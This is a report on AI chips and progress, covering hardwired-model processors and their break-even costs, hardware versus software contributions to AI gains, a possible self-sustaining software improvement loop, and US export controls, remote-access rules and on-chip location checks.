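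Nvidia made its own deal with Groq in December 2025, reportedly for $20 billion. SiliconANGLE describes it as a licence for Groq's technology, while Asianet Newsable's *AMD Buys Toronto AI Chip Startup Taalas* calls it a purchase of assets. heise online reports that Nvidia also took on much of Groq's design team. In March 2026 Nvidia presented the Groq 3 processor, which keeps weights in on-chip memory that software can rewrite.

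Neither company is giving up on GPUs. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, expects GPUs to keep most of the market because they can run newly developed models. IT Masters Mag's *AMD adquiere Taalas para reforzar sus chips de inferencia AI* reports that AMD also agreed in July to integrate Cerebras's chips into its systems, so it is not relying on fixed weights alone.

### When does a fixed chip pay for itself?

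A buyer who considers hardwired cards has to compare their cost with that of the GPUs they would replace. If *F* is the one-off cost of wiring in a model, *N* the number of cards and *P* the price of each, then the cards pay for themselves after

(*F*/*N* + *P*) / (*u* × *S* − *E*)

months. Here *S* is what it costs per month to rent the GPU capacity that one fully busy card replaces, *u* is the share of the time that the card has work to do, and *E* is its monthly running cost.

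Taalas had announced no price for HC1 at its launch, so these numbers are only rough assumptions:

- Wiring in a model costs $10 million. Taalas's vice president of products, Paresh Kharya, told The Next Platform that training a model costs 100 times as much as adapting the chip to it, and $10 million is a hundredth of a $1 billion training run.
- A card costs $5,000.
- A busy card replaces one GPU, which rents for about $2.50 an hour or $1,800 a month. This matches the earlier estimate in which an H200 with 100 users produced nearly as many tokens as HC1.
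- Electricity and space for the card cost $100 a month.

| Number of cards | Months to break even if always busy | Months if busy half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62 | 131 |
| 1,000 | 8.8 | 19 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | 7.5 |

Even with 10,000 cards that are always busy, the model has to stay in use for three and a half months after the cards arrive. Production takes two months, so the model has to stay in use until five and a half months after its release, more than three times as long as a leading model typically remains the best. Deep Blue's designers had the same problem when better search methods appeared after they had finished their chip, but a new chip took them years instead of two months.

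The low-use column is worse because a buyer can stop renting GPUs when there is no work, or use them for another model, while a hardwired card sits idle until someone needs its particular model. If GPU rents fell by half, the 10,000 busy cards would take seven and a half months to recover their cost.

The calculation leaves out the value of speed. A GPU can serve many users at once, but it can't give any one of them 17,000 tokens a second. Some customers may pay much more for that speed, for example to run a voice assistant or a program that calls a model hundreds of times in a row. If these customers paid twice the GPU price for the same work, 1,000 busy cards would break even in a little over four months instead of nearly nine.

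Wiring a model into a chip would be easiest to justify when the model can do one job well enough for years, such as recognising speech or detecting objects in a camera's pictures. According to heise online, Taalas is aiming its chips at data centres, where customers change models more often, rather than at the small devices that usually run such models.

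## How much of AI's progress comes from chips and how much from software?

Software may account for about half of AI's recent progress, but nobody has measured its share well. In hardware, companies have gained more from specialising chips and buying more of them than from better manufacturing. The contributions of hardware and software are also hard to separate, because some of the best software ideas bring large gains only in very large training runs.

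A developer can get more computation from better transistors, more specialised chip designs and a larger number of chips. Better software adds to these gains by reaching the same result with less computation.

### Nvidia's thousandfold gain

Nvidia's K20X, a GPU from 2012, could do about 4 trillion operations a second. The H100, from 2022, can do up to 4,000 trillion. In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Nvidia's Dally (2023) divided this thousandfold gain among four causes. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extended the comparison to the B200, which can do 20,000 trillion.

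| Cause | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 32 |
| Complex instructions, such as matrix instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Better manufacturing | 2.5 | 3 |
| Skipping zeros (sparsity) | 2 | 2 |
| Twice as much silicon in each GPU | – | 2 |
| All causes multiplied | 1,000 | 4,800 |

A factor of 2.5 from manufacturing over ten years is only about 10 percent a year. The other three causes multiply to a factor of 400, or about 82 percent a year. In *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article on Nvidia's blog, Merritt writes that the previous generation of engineers, by contrast, could rely mostly on transistors becoming smaller and faster.

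The thousandfold figure compares operations on 32-bit numbers on the K20X with operations on 8-bit numbers on the H100. It also assumes that half of the network's weights are zeros in a pattern the chip can skip. For a network without such zeros, the gain is 500-fold.

Dally's split probably understates manufacturing too. The H100 has about 80 billion transistors, 11 times as many as the K20X, and Nvidia needed them to fit in so many multipliers. The extra transistors and the matrix instructions each increased the gain from the other, so the credit each gets depends on which is counted first, as with hardware and software in chess.

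### Which gains can designers repeat?

Shorter numbers brought the largest gain, but most of that gain has already been made. In Dally's figures for 45-nanometre chips, a 32-bit integer multiplication uses 3.1 picojoules and an 8-bit one uses 0.2, so the longer one takes about 16 times as much energy. Going from 8 bits to 4 added only a factor of two to his total and already loses some accuracy, and two more halvings would leave a number with a single bit.

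Designers can still choose better values for the bits they have. Dally proposes logarithmic numbers, in which each value is a fixed multiple of the one before. With four bits and steps of about 19 percent, rounding changes a number by at most 9 percent. The maximum is 13 percent for a similar floating-point format and 33 percent for integers (1.5 has to become 1 or 2). The chip can multiply two logarithmic numbers by adding their logarithms, but it has to convert the numbers before it can add them. Dally's design does most of the conversion once per sum instead of once per number.

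Complex instructions contributed a factor of 12.5 in both of his breakdowns. Fetching and decoding now use so little of a matrix instruction's energy that removing them would make the chip at most about 1.3 times as efficient.

The gain from sparsity also stayed at a factor of two. Chips could skip more zeros if researchers found ways to remove more than half the weights without harming the network, or to make use of zeros in the numbers that pass between layers. Nvidia doubled the silicon by joining two chips, each as large as a factory can print. It could join more, but buyers would have to pay for the extra silicon and power. By Dally's figures, speed rose 5,000-fold and efficiency 1,250-fold over the 12 years, which implies that power per GPU rose about fourfold.

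Manufacturing is the only cause on the list that has kept producing gains for decades, though they now come slowly. Dally expects another factor of 10 in efficiency from sparsity, number formats and moving data less. He expects a factor of 10 to 100 from more efficient and specialised models, which is mostly a forecast about software.

Adi Fuchs and David Wentzlaff made a more general case for such limits in their 2019 paper *The Accelerator Wall*. They used data sheets from thousands of chips to model the gains from better transistors, then looked at how much of the improvement in GPUs, FPGAs and ASICs was left to credit to better design. Specialising a chip means looking for the best way to use a given number of transistors on one problem. If that number stops growing, designers eventually run out of better arrangements, and the gains from specialisation shrink.

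Neural networks have partly avoided this because the problem kept changing. Discovering that 8 bits were enough brought a larger gain than any circuit for multiplying 32-bit numbers could have. But that discovery came from research on networks, so it's arguable whether the factor of 16 should be credited to hardware.

### Better chips or more chips?

Performance per dollar improves more slowly than performance per chip, because newer chips cost more. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that AI hardware's performance per dollar was improving by about 30 percent a year and its energy efficiency by about 40 percent. These rates are much lower than Dally's doubling every year, partly because Epoch compared chips using the same number format.

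The world's total AI computing capacity grows much faster, multiplying by about 3.3 each year, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). If each dollar buys 1.3 times as much computation as a year earlier, spending has to multiply by about 2.5 each year to account for the rest. The two estimates measure performance somewhat differently, but they suggest that extra spending adds more capacity than better chips do.

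### How fast does software improve?

Researchers usually measure software progress by how much less computation it takes each year to train a model to a given level of performance. If one model needs 10²⁵ operations and an equally good one a year later needs 10²⁴, efficiency has improved tenfold. Most estimates also count better training data as software progress.

Anson Ho and colleagues made the best-known estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They fitted a statistical model to data on language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, fell by a factor of about 3 each year.

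*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and another group of colleagues, estimates software progress at about 6 times a year. It combines the results of many tests into one scale of capability, fits a line relating capability to the logarithm of training computation, and measures how far better software has shifted that line.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used a simpler method on models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, it drew a line through the models that had each set a new low for the computation used to reach that level. On the median line, the computation needed fell by a factor of 16 a year. A weighted average, with weights the author chose by judgement, gave a factor of 60.

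Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay by Ho, reviews these estimates and adds a personal guess of 10.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pre-training | 6 | 2–50 |
| MIRI | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16 or 60 | 2–200 for its forecast of 20 |
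| Epoch AI | All training | 10 | 2–50 |

### Why the estimates differ

The highest numbers measure how quickly followers catch up, not how quickly the leader advances. A follower can train a small model on the answers of a large one, a method called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of a larger model's abilities with 3 percent of its training computation. This is a 33-fold gain in efficiency only if we leave out the computation that went into the larger model. Distilling an existing model doesn't show how to build the first model at a new level.

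The estimates also cover different years and stages of training. The estimate of 3 leaves out post-training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason through problems. Post-training has become a much larger part of the work since 2023, and the newer estimates include some of it. The newer estimates also rely on test scores, which can rise because developers prepare their models for the tests.

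Extrapolating from a few AI models can give absurd results. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training computation. If that rate continued for a year, efficiency would increase by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. Statistical models reduce the effect of such cases but need stronger assumptions. The 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time, and the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this assumption could change the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

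A direct comparison supports a figure at the lower end. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training computation as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Epoch AI uses this comparison to calculate a gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

These rates allow a rough estimate of software's share of progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used to train leading models has grown 4 to 5 times a year since 2010. If that figure is 4.5 and every doubling counts equally, software accounts for 42 percent of the combined growth when it improves 3 times a year, and 60 percent when it improves 10 times. The calculation assumes that growth in computation and improvement in software are independent, which they may not be.

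### Gains that appear only at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the innovations behind the 2024 estimate, which implies a total efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more computation it needed. Most changes reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7, but all the changes together made the network only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading kind of language model before the transformer. Including published estimates for changes they hadn't tested brought the total gain to about 76-fold.

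Among transformers and LSTMs trained at different sizes, the transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a modest level of accuracy to 29-fold at a higher one. This happens when one method's errors fall faster than the other's as computation increases.

If the transformer's advantage is proportional to the fourth root of the computation, a tenfold advantage in a small experiment becomes a hundredfold advantage in a training run that uses 10,000 times as much computation. As companies buy more chips, a study that tracks efficiency over time would then record steady software progress, even if nobody invented anything new.

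Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold by extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² operations, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023. The change from LSTMs to early transformers contributes a factor of 352, and a better balance between network size and the amount of training text contributes a further factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale.

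The measured rate also depends on the older method chosen for comparison. Mixture-of-experts transformers are about twice as efficient as ordinary ones at every scale. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models seems to improve by 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs, but doesn't improve at all when compared with ordinary transformers.

This is a long extrapolation, though. The networks in these experiments had at most 29 million weights, and a typical notable model of 2023 used more than 100,000 times as much computation as the largest LSTM tested. The 2024 study allowed for this kind of scale effect in some versions of its model and found it negligible, although data from published models may be too noisy to reveal it. Also, 22,000 is still 6.5 times the new total.

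Better data could explain some of that gap. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared improvements in models from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 with improvements in training text over about the same period. Data made the larger difference in this test. Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that the work on models was much less important, but their result suggests that "algorithmic progress" is partly progress in selecting and cleaning text.

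### Years for a chip, hours for code

A new chip usually takes years to design, and customers must then buy and install it, while new code can run on existing chips the same day. Dally reports that software alone made Nvidia's A100 up to 2.5 times as fast at training within two and a half years. Over the same period, the new H100 with its own software reached up to 6.7 times the A100's original speed. If both figures applied to the same network, the new chip would have added a factor of 2.7, only slightly more than the software.

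Some software improvements are slow to take effect. A faster kernel helps immediately, but a new network design or better training data helps only after someone has trained a new model, which can take months.

Even a small speedup saves many GPU hours at this scale. Training the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 took 1.72 million GPU hours, according to Yazdanbakhsh, so code that ran 1 percent faster would have saved about 17,000 hours.

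### AI systems that write faster code

AI systems have begun to do some of the work of making AI software faster. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, has language models propose changes to a program, tests each version automatically and builds on the best ones. Google said AlphaEvolve made an important kernel for its Gemini models 23 percent faster, which reduced Gemini's training time by 1 percent. The work took days instead of the weeks engineers would have needed.

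Anthropic tests its models by asking them to speed up a program that trains a small language model. The company reports a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025 and about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic took these measurements itself, but moderate errors wouldn't account for such a large improvement.

The size of a speed-up depends on how slow the original program was, so a 52-fold gain on a test doesn't mean that AI can make real training 52 times as fast. The FlashAttention-4 kernel already reaches 71 percent of a B200's peak, so even a perfect kernel for the same calculation would be only 1.4 times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to make some AI-assisted progress come in short spurts. They also expect AI to help most where a computer can easily check the result, such as a kernel's speed.

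AI can also shorten parts of chip design. AlphaEvolve proposed removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU, and Google's engineers adopted the change. In 2021, Google researchers reported that another AI system could arrange a chip's large blocks in under six hours, a job that takes engineers months. Outside researchers have disputed how much better that system is than existing design tools. Engineers still have to verify the whole chip, and manufacturing it still takes months.

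### Could software progress feed on itself?

If AI can improve the software behind AI, progress might speed up without any new chips. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, examine what would happen once AI systems could do all the work of AI researchers:

1. The chips that companies already own could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, so software would improve faster than it does today.
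2. Better software would make the automated researchers more capable or let more of them run on the same chips.
3. Each further improvement would be harder to find, because researchers tend to find the easy ones first.
4. Progress would keep accelerating if research capacity grew faster than the difficulty.

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes six months and lets twice as many AI researchers run. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes four and a half months and the third less than three and a half. If each needs three times as much work, the second takes nine months and the third more than thirteen, so progress slows down.

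Eth and Davidson compare past growth in efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. For language models, they estimate that efficiency doubles about every six months, which is probably faster than research effort has grown. They conclude that the feedback could overcome the growing difficulty. Other published estimates fall on both sides of the threshold.

### Experiments need chips

The most important objection is that researchers learn what works by training models, and their experiments compete for a fixed number of chips. A million automated researchers might therefore spend most of their time waiting for chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that OpenAI used 10 percent of its research computation in 2024 for the final training of its products and the rest for experiments and other training.

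Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips could run more of them. This works only if small experiments are informative. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, but their results were inconclusive.

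The findings of Gundlach and colleagues add a second problem, because even a good idea may need a large training run before it brings much benefit. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version with the formula

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *A* is the quality of the software, *T* is the amount of training computation, and min means the smaller of the two. If *T* is 10, improving *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Improving it from 10 to 1,000 achieves nothing until the developer gets more chips.

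Data could be a bottleneck too. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a shortage of examples of real work would slow the explosion but not stop it from accelerating. Epoch AI's Ho suggests that better data might keep improving models without larger training runs. Even so, he thinks limits on computation make a software-only explosion less likely than he used to believe, though he doesn't rule it out.

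### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to put numbers on the loop in September 2026. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress would keep speeding up with no growth in chips or human researchers. In their model, this happens when the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

- How much software efficiency grows for a given growth in research effort. They use 1, because both have roughly tripled each year.
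- How much a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests, adds to research effort.
- How much better software raises the index. They use 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

The second number must therefore be greater than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent per point. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

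The estimate of the actual value is based on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them four times as productive. In early 2025, when the index was about 16 points lower, the benefit was probably close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. The product of the three numbers is a little under 0.6, so each gain in software leads to further, successively smaller gains.

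The result depends heavily on the speed of software progress. Cunningham and colleagues use the 2024 estimate of 3 times a year. With research effort still tripling each year and everything else unchanged, other estimates give different thresholds:

| Software gain per year | Growth in efficiency relative to research effort | Extra research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | 15% |
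| 6 | 1.6 | 9% |
| 10 | 2.1 | 7% |

If software progress were 6 times a year, the loop would be close to self-sustaining, and at Ho's guess of 10 times a year, it would already be self-sustaining. But the last two rows may overstate research's contribution. If half of the measured software progress at 3 times a year came from larger training runs, the threshold would rise to about 31 percent. Research effort may also be growing much faster now than when the 2024 study collected its data. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used by AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months.

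The 9 percent could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their gain, and faster engineering doesn't speed up research by the same amount if experiments still have to wait for chips. But the 9 percent is an average over 16 points, and the recent rate could be higher. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the current figure would be about 17 percent, above the 15 percent threshold.

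An acceleration could also remain narrow. AI systems might become very good at optimising code and solving other problems whose answers are easy to check, while improving more slowly at work that requires judgement. The software loop could then sustain itself without speeding up the wider economy to a similar degree.

A loop that includes chips could succeed even if one based only on software fails. Better models bring in revenue, companies use it to buy chips, and the chips support larger experiments and training runs. This loop is slower because someone has to build data centres and supply them with power. In the United States, local opposition helped stop at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

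## What can be controlled through chips, and what cannot?

Governments can control who buys large numbers of advanced AI chips and, to a lesser degree, who rents them. They have much less control over which algorithms owners run on programmable chips, and almost none over software that is already published. Any limit on computing power also weakens over time, because better software lets the same chips do more.

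### Why chips are easier to control than code

Training a leading AI model takes data, algorithms and a great deal of computation. Data and algorithms are files, which anyone who has them can copy at almost no cost. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that computation is easier to govern because of four properties:

- **Detectability.** Large-scale training often needs thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power.
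- **Excludability.** A seller can refuse to hand over a chip, while it is much harder to keep people away from an algorithm or a trained model.
- **Quantifiability.** Governments can count chips and calculate how much each one can do.
- **A concentrated supply chain.** A few companies dominate chip design, manufacturing and the lithography machines that print the smallest features.

Detection works well only for the largest data centres. A cluster of 750 H100s uses about 530 kilowatts before cooling, low enough for an ordinary industrial building. Single chips are even easier to hide. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet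 Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Nobody knows how many other shipments investigators missed.

The supply chain is still concentrated, though restrictions give China a reason to build its own. The headline of James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, already describes homemade chips as cornering the Chinese market. Chinese factories still buy foreign equipment, however. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) describes a proposed US law, the MATCH Act, that would also restrict sales of older lithography machines and etching tools. US allies would have 150 days to adopt similar rules before the United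 States acted alone.

The United States also tried to control trained models directly. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created an export category for the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The government never enforced the rule, and it removed the category in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports. The remaining controls are mostly on hardware.

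### How US rules score a chip

US export rules rate an AI chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulates per second (in trillions) × bit length

The TPP formula removes two ambiguities in advertised speeds. Cadence, which sells chip-design software, points out that some companies count a multiply-accumulate as one operation and others as two, and that a chip can do many more operations a second on shorter numbers. TPP always counts a multiply-accumulate as two operations and weights each operation in proportion to the length of the numbers.

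Published GPU speeds already include the factor of 2 in the TPP formula. An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. At 8 bits it does twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so its TPP is the same.

| Chip | 16-bit operations a second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
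| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,912 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8,000 |

If a chip scores differently in different number formats, the highest score counts. Nvidia's Rubin would score 64,000 at 16 bits but 140,000 at 4 bits, so its TPP is 140,000. Any speed gained by skipping zeros doesn't count. If the two numbers in a multiplication have different lengths, the longer one sets the bit length.

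Under the rules of October 2023, a data-centre chip falls into the stricter of two control tiers if its TPP is at least 4,800. The rules also limit performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres, because designers could otherwise avoid the TPP limit by dividing a large chip into several small ones. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 is in the stricter tier if its density is at least 5.92. The second tier starts at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. The version in the Federal Register (2023) applies the same limits to devices in the encryption categories, so classifying an AI chip as security hardware doesn't exempt it.

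Nvidia made the H20 for China, and it falls just outside both tiers. Its TPP is 32 points below 2,400, and its density is about 2.9.

The low score understates how useful the H20 is for running finished models. To generate each token for one user, a chip has to read all the model's weights, which limits an H100 running Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits to about 210 tokens a second. The H20 has faster memory, so its limit is 250, although its TPP is less than a sixth of the H100's. In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China after all, citing the speed of the chip's memory and of its connections to other chips.

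### A chess chip scores almost zero

TPP is useful for comparing chips that run neural networks, but it can miss powerful hardware that does something else. Deep Blue's chess chip mostly compared priorities, looked up values and added them. Even if it did ten 16-bit multiply-accumulates for each of its 2.5 million positions a second, its TPP would be 0.0008. All 480 chips in the machine that beat Kasparov would total about 0.4. These are rough estimates, but no reasonable assumption would bring the chess chip near the limits.

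A chess machine's low score does no harm, because the rules are meant to restrict AI and military computing. But it shows that TPP measures how well a chip suits one kind of algorithm. If a future AI method depended mainly on search or table lookups, a chip built for it could be very capable and still score low.

HC1, the Taalas chip with a model in its wiring, is a harder case. Its stated speed is equivalent to 272 trillion operations a second. If its wired-in multiplications count and the bit length is 4, its TPP is about 1,100, below every limit in the 2023 rules. This is also an estimate, and it depends on how officials would apply the rule's notes:

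- The longer number in each multiplication sets the bit length. If the inputs to HC1's layers have 8 bits, the score is about 2,200, and if they have 16 bits, it is about 4,400. With HC1's area of 815 square millimetres, the last figure would put it in the second tier.
- The rule uses the highest speed theoretically possible, not the speed for one user. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers. If HC1 could process a different token in each layer at once, its score could be up to 32 times higher.
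- Some hardwired designs add together the inputs that share a weight, so they need far fewer multipliers. Counting only those multipliers could lower such a chip's score by a factor of up to 180.

The same chip could therefore be uncontrolled or far above the strictest limit. As a fallback, a separate rule from January 2025 presumes that a logic chip made with an advanced process is a controlled data-centre chip unless the companies involved can show otherwise. One way to do so under the original rule was to show that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, but HC1 has 53 billion. Morrison Foerster reports that in November 2026 the government narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption.

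Scores used in export controls have measured unusual processors poorly before. A review by NIST, the US standards agency, explained that the formula in the 1987 US regulations gave a processor with no addition or multiplication instructions a "processing data rate" of zero. Rapid progress caused problems for a later score, composite theoretical performance. The Bureau of Export Administration (2002) raised one limit on microprocessors from 6,500 to 12,000 million theoretical operations a second in a single step. By 2006, the government had concluded that this score couldn't keep up with changes in chip design. According to the Federal Register (2006), it didn't distinguish cheap, widely available processors from specialised supercomputers.

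The replacement counted only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more. That made sense for the supercomputers of the time but would be a poor way to rate today's AI chips. Nvidia's B300 would score far below the older B200 by that measure, though the B300 runs neural networks at least as well.

### The H200 and two governments

In January 2026, the United States made it easier to sell China some chips that are well above the 2023 limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, which the rule names as an example alongside Nvidia's H200, is just below both limits. The B200 exceeds both.

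Exporters have to meet several conditions. Shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, and an independent American laboratory has to test samples from each shipment. The buyer must screen its own customers, including those who use the chips remotely.

The bandwidth limit partly corrects the weakness that the H20 exposed, but it covers only DRAM, the memory beside the chip in a GPU. A processor that stores model weights in SRAM or in its wiring can read them much faster without using any DRAM bandwidth.

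Few H200s had reached China by July, when the head of US export controls, Jeffrey Kessler, said there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Sales then rose. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended in October, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). In November, the company said it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason.

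By then, China was blocking the chips more effectively than the United States was. Beijing required its own import licences, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Governments can therefore keep chips out of a country, but in this case China did much of the blocking itself, to help its own chip industry.

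US licensing also has to establish who the buyer really is. Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips* describes a *New York Times* investigation of New Matrix, a company approved to buy H200s. Reporters found no sign of activity at its address, and its owners had ties to a private equity firm under US restrictions. Two analysts suspected the company was a front. A precise technical limit is of little use if a restricted company can buy through another one, though this case doesn't prove that anyone misused the chips.

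### Renting chips instead of buying them

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it, by sending its programs to a data centre abroad and receiving the results. US officials used to advise that renting out computing power in this way wasn't an export, because the customer received no hardware, software or technology.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The limit applies to one data centre or to several linked ones. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that this equals about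 750 H100s or H200s. The limit is also equal to about 330 B200s or 86 Rubins, which is not much more than one 72-GPU rack of Rubins.

The rule can affect chips that are already in place. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the owner of a foreign data centre needs authorisation if it later offers restricted customers more than the permitted amount. Suppliers must ask foreign data centres who their customers are, and must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign to resolve. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies based in the United States.

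Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that a licence may be necessary even if the restricted company never uses the chips itself, because the rule also covers training or supplying models for such companies. Applying the rule therefore requires knowing what the computation is for, which can't be determined by counting chips.

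It is uncertain whether the government has the authority to do this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had asked Congress for a new law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one.

Congress may settle the question. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that, by early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence law:

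| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track the location of exported AI chips or monitor stocks of them |
| MATCH Act | Restrict chipmaking equipment and require US permission to service some of it |

Congress had not yet passed the defence law, so none of the three was in force.

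### Checks inside the chip

Paper records can't show where a chip goes after delivery. Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features of the chip or its basic software that would let a regulator check this remotely. Most proposals cover the chip's location, whether its owner has a valid licence, or how much the owner has used it.

To check a chip's location, a server at a known place sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. An owner could make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but couldn't make it seem closer, provided the key stays inside the chip.

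Nvidia already has a tool of this general kind, Fleet Intelligence. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the tool combines server data with measurements of communication delays and covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is a sixth of the number of H200s that were waiting in Hong Kong. Martin reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) that Nvidia will require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use it.

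The method can identify a chip's region but not its building. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, which corresponds to a timing error of only a third of a millisecond. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not always Singapore from the part of Malaysia across the strait.

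A smuggler is also unlikely to install tracking software. The lack of a signal would be a warning, but someone would still have to look for the chip. Nvidia plans physical inspections too, although TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company hasn't announced any penalties.

In a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues described chips that work fully only with a digitally signed licence, which the owner would have to renew. The licence could also cover a fixed amount of computation. A licence for 10²¹ operations would last an H100 about 12 days at full speed. To enforce the limit, the chip would need a counter that its owner couldn't reset.

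Parts of this technology exist. Intel has sold server processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence, and GPUs have counters that programmers use to measure performance. But neither was designed to resist tampering by an owner with physical access to the chip and months to work on it. Nvidia has not announced a GPU that uses either one for export control.

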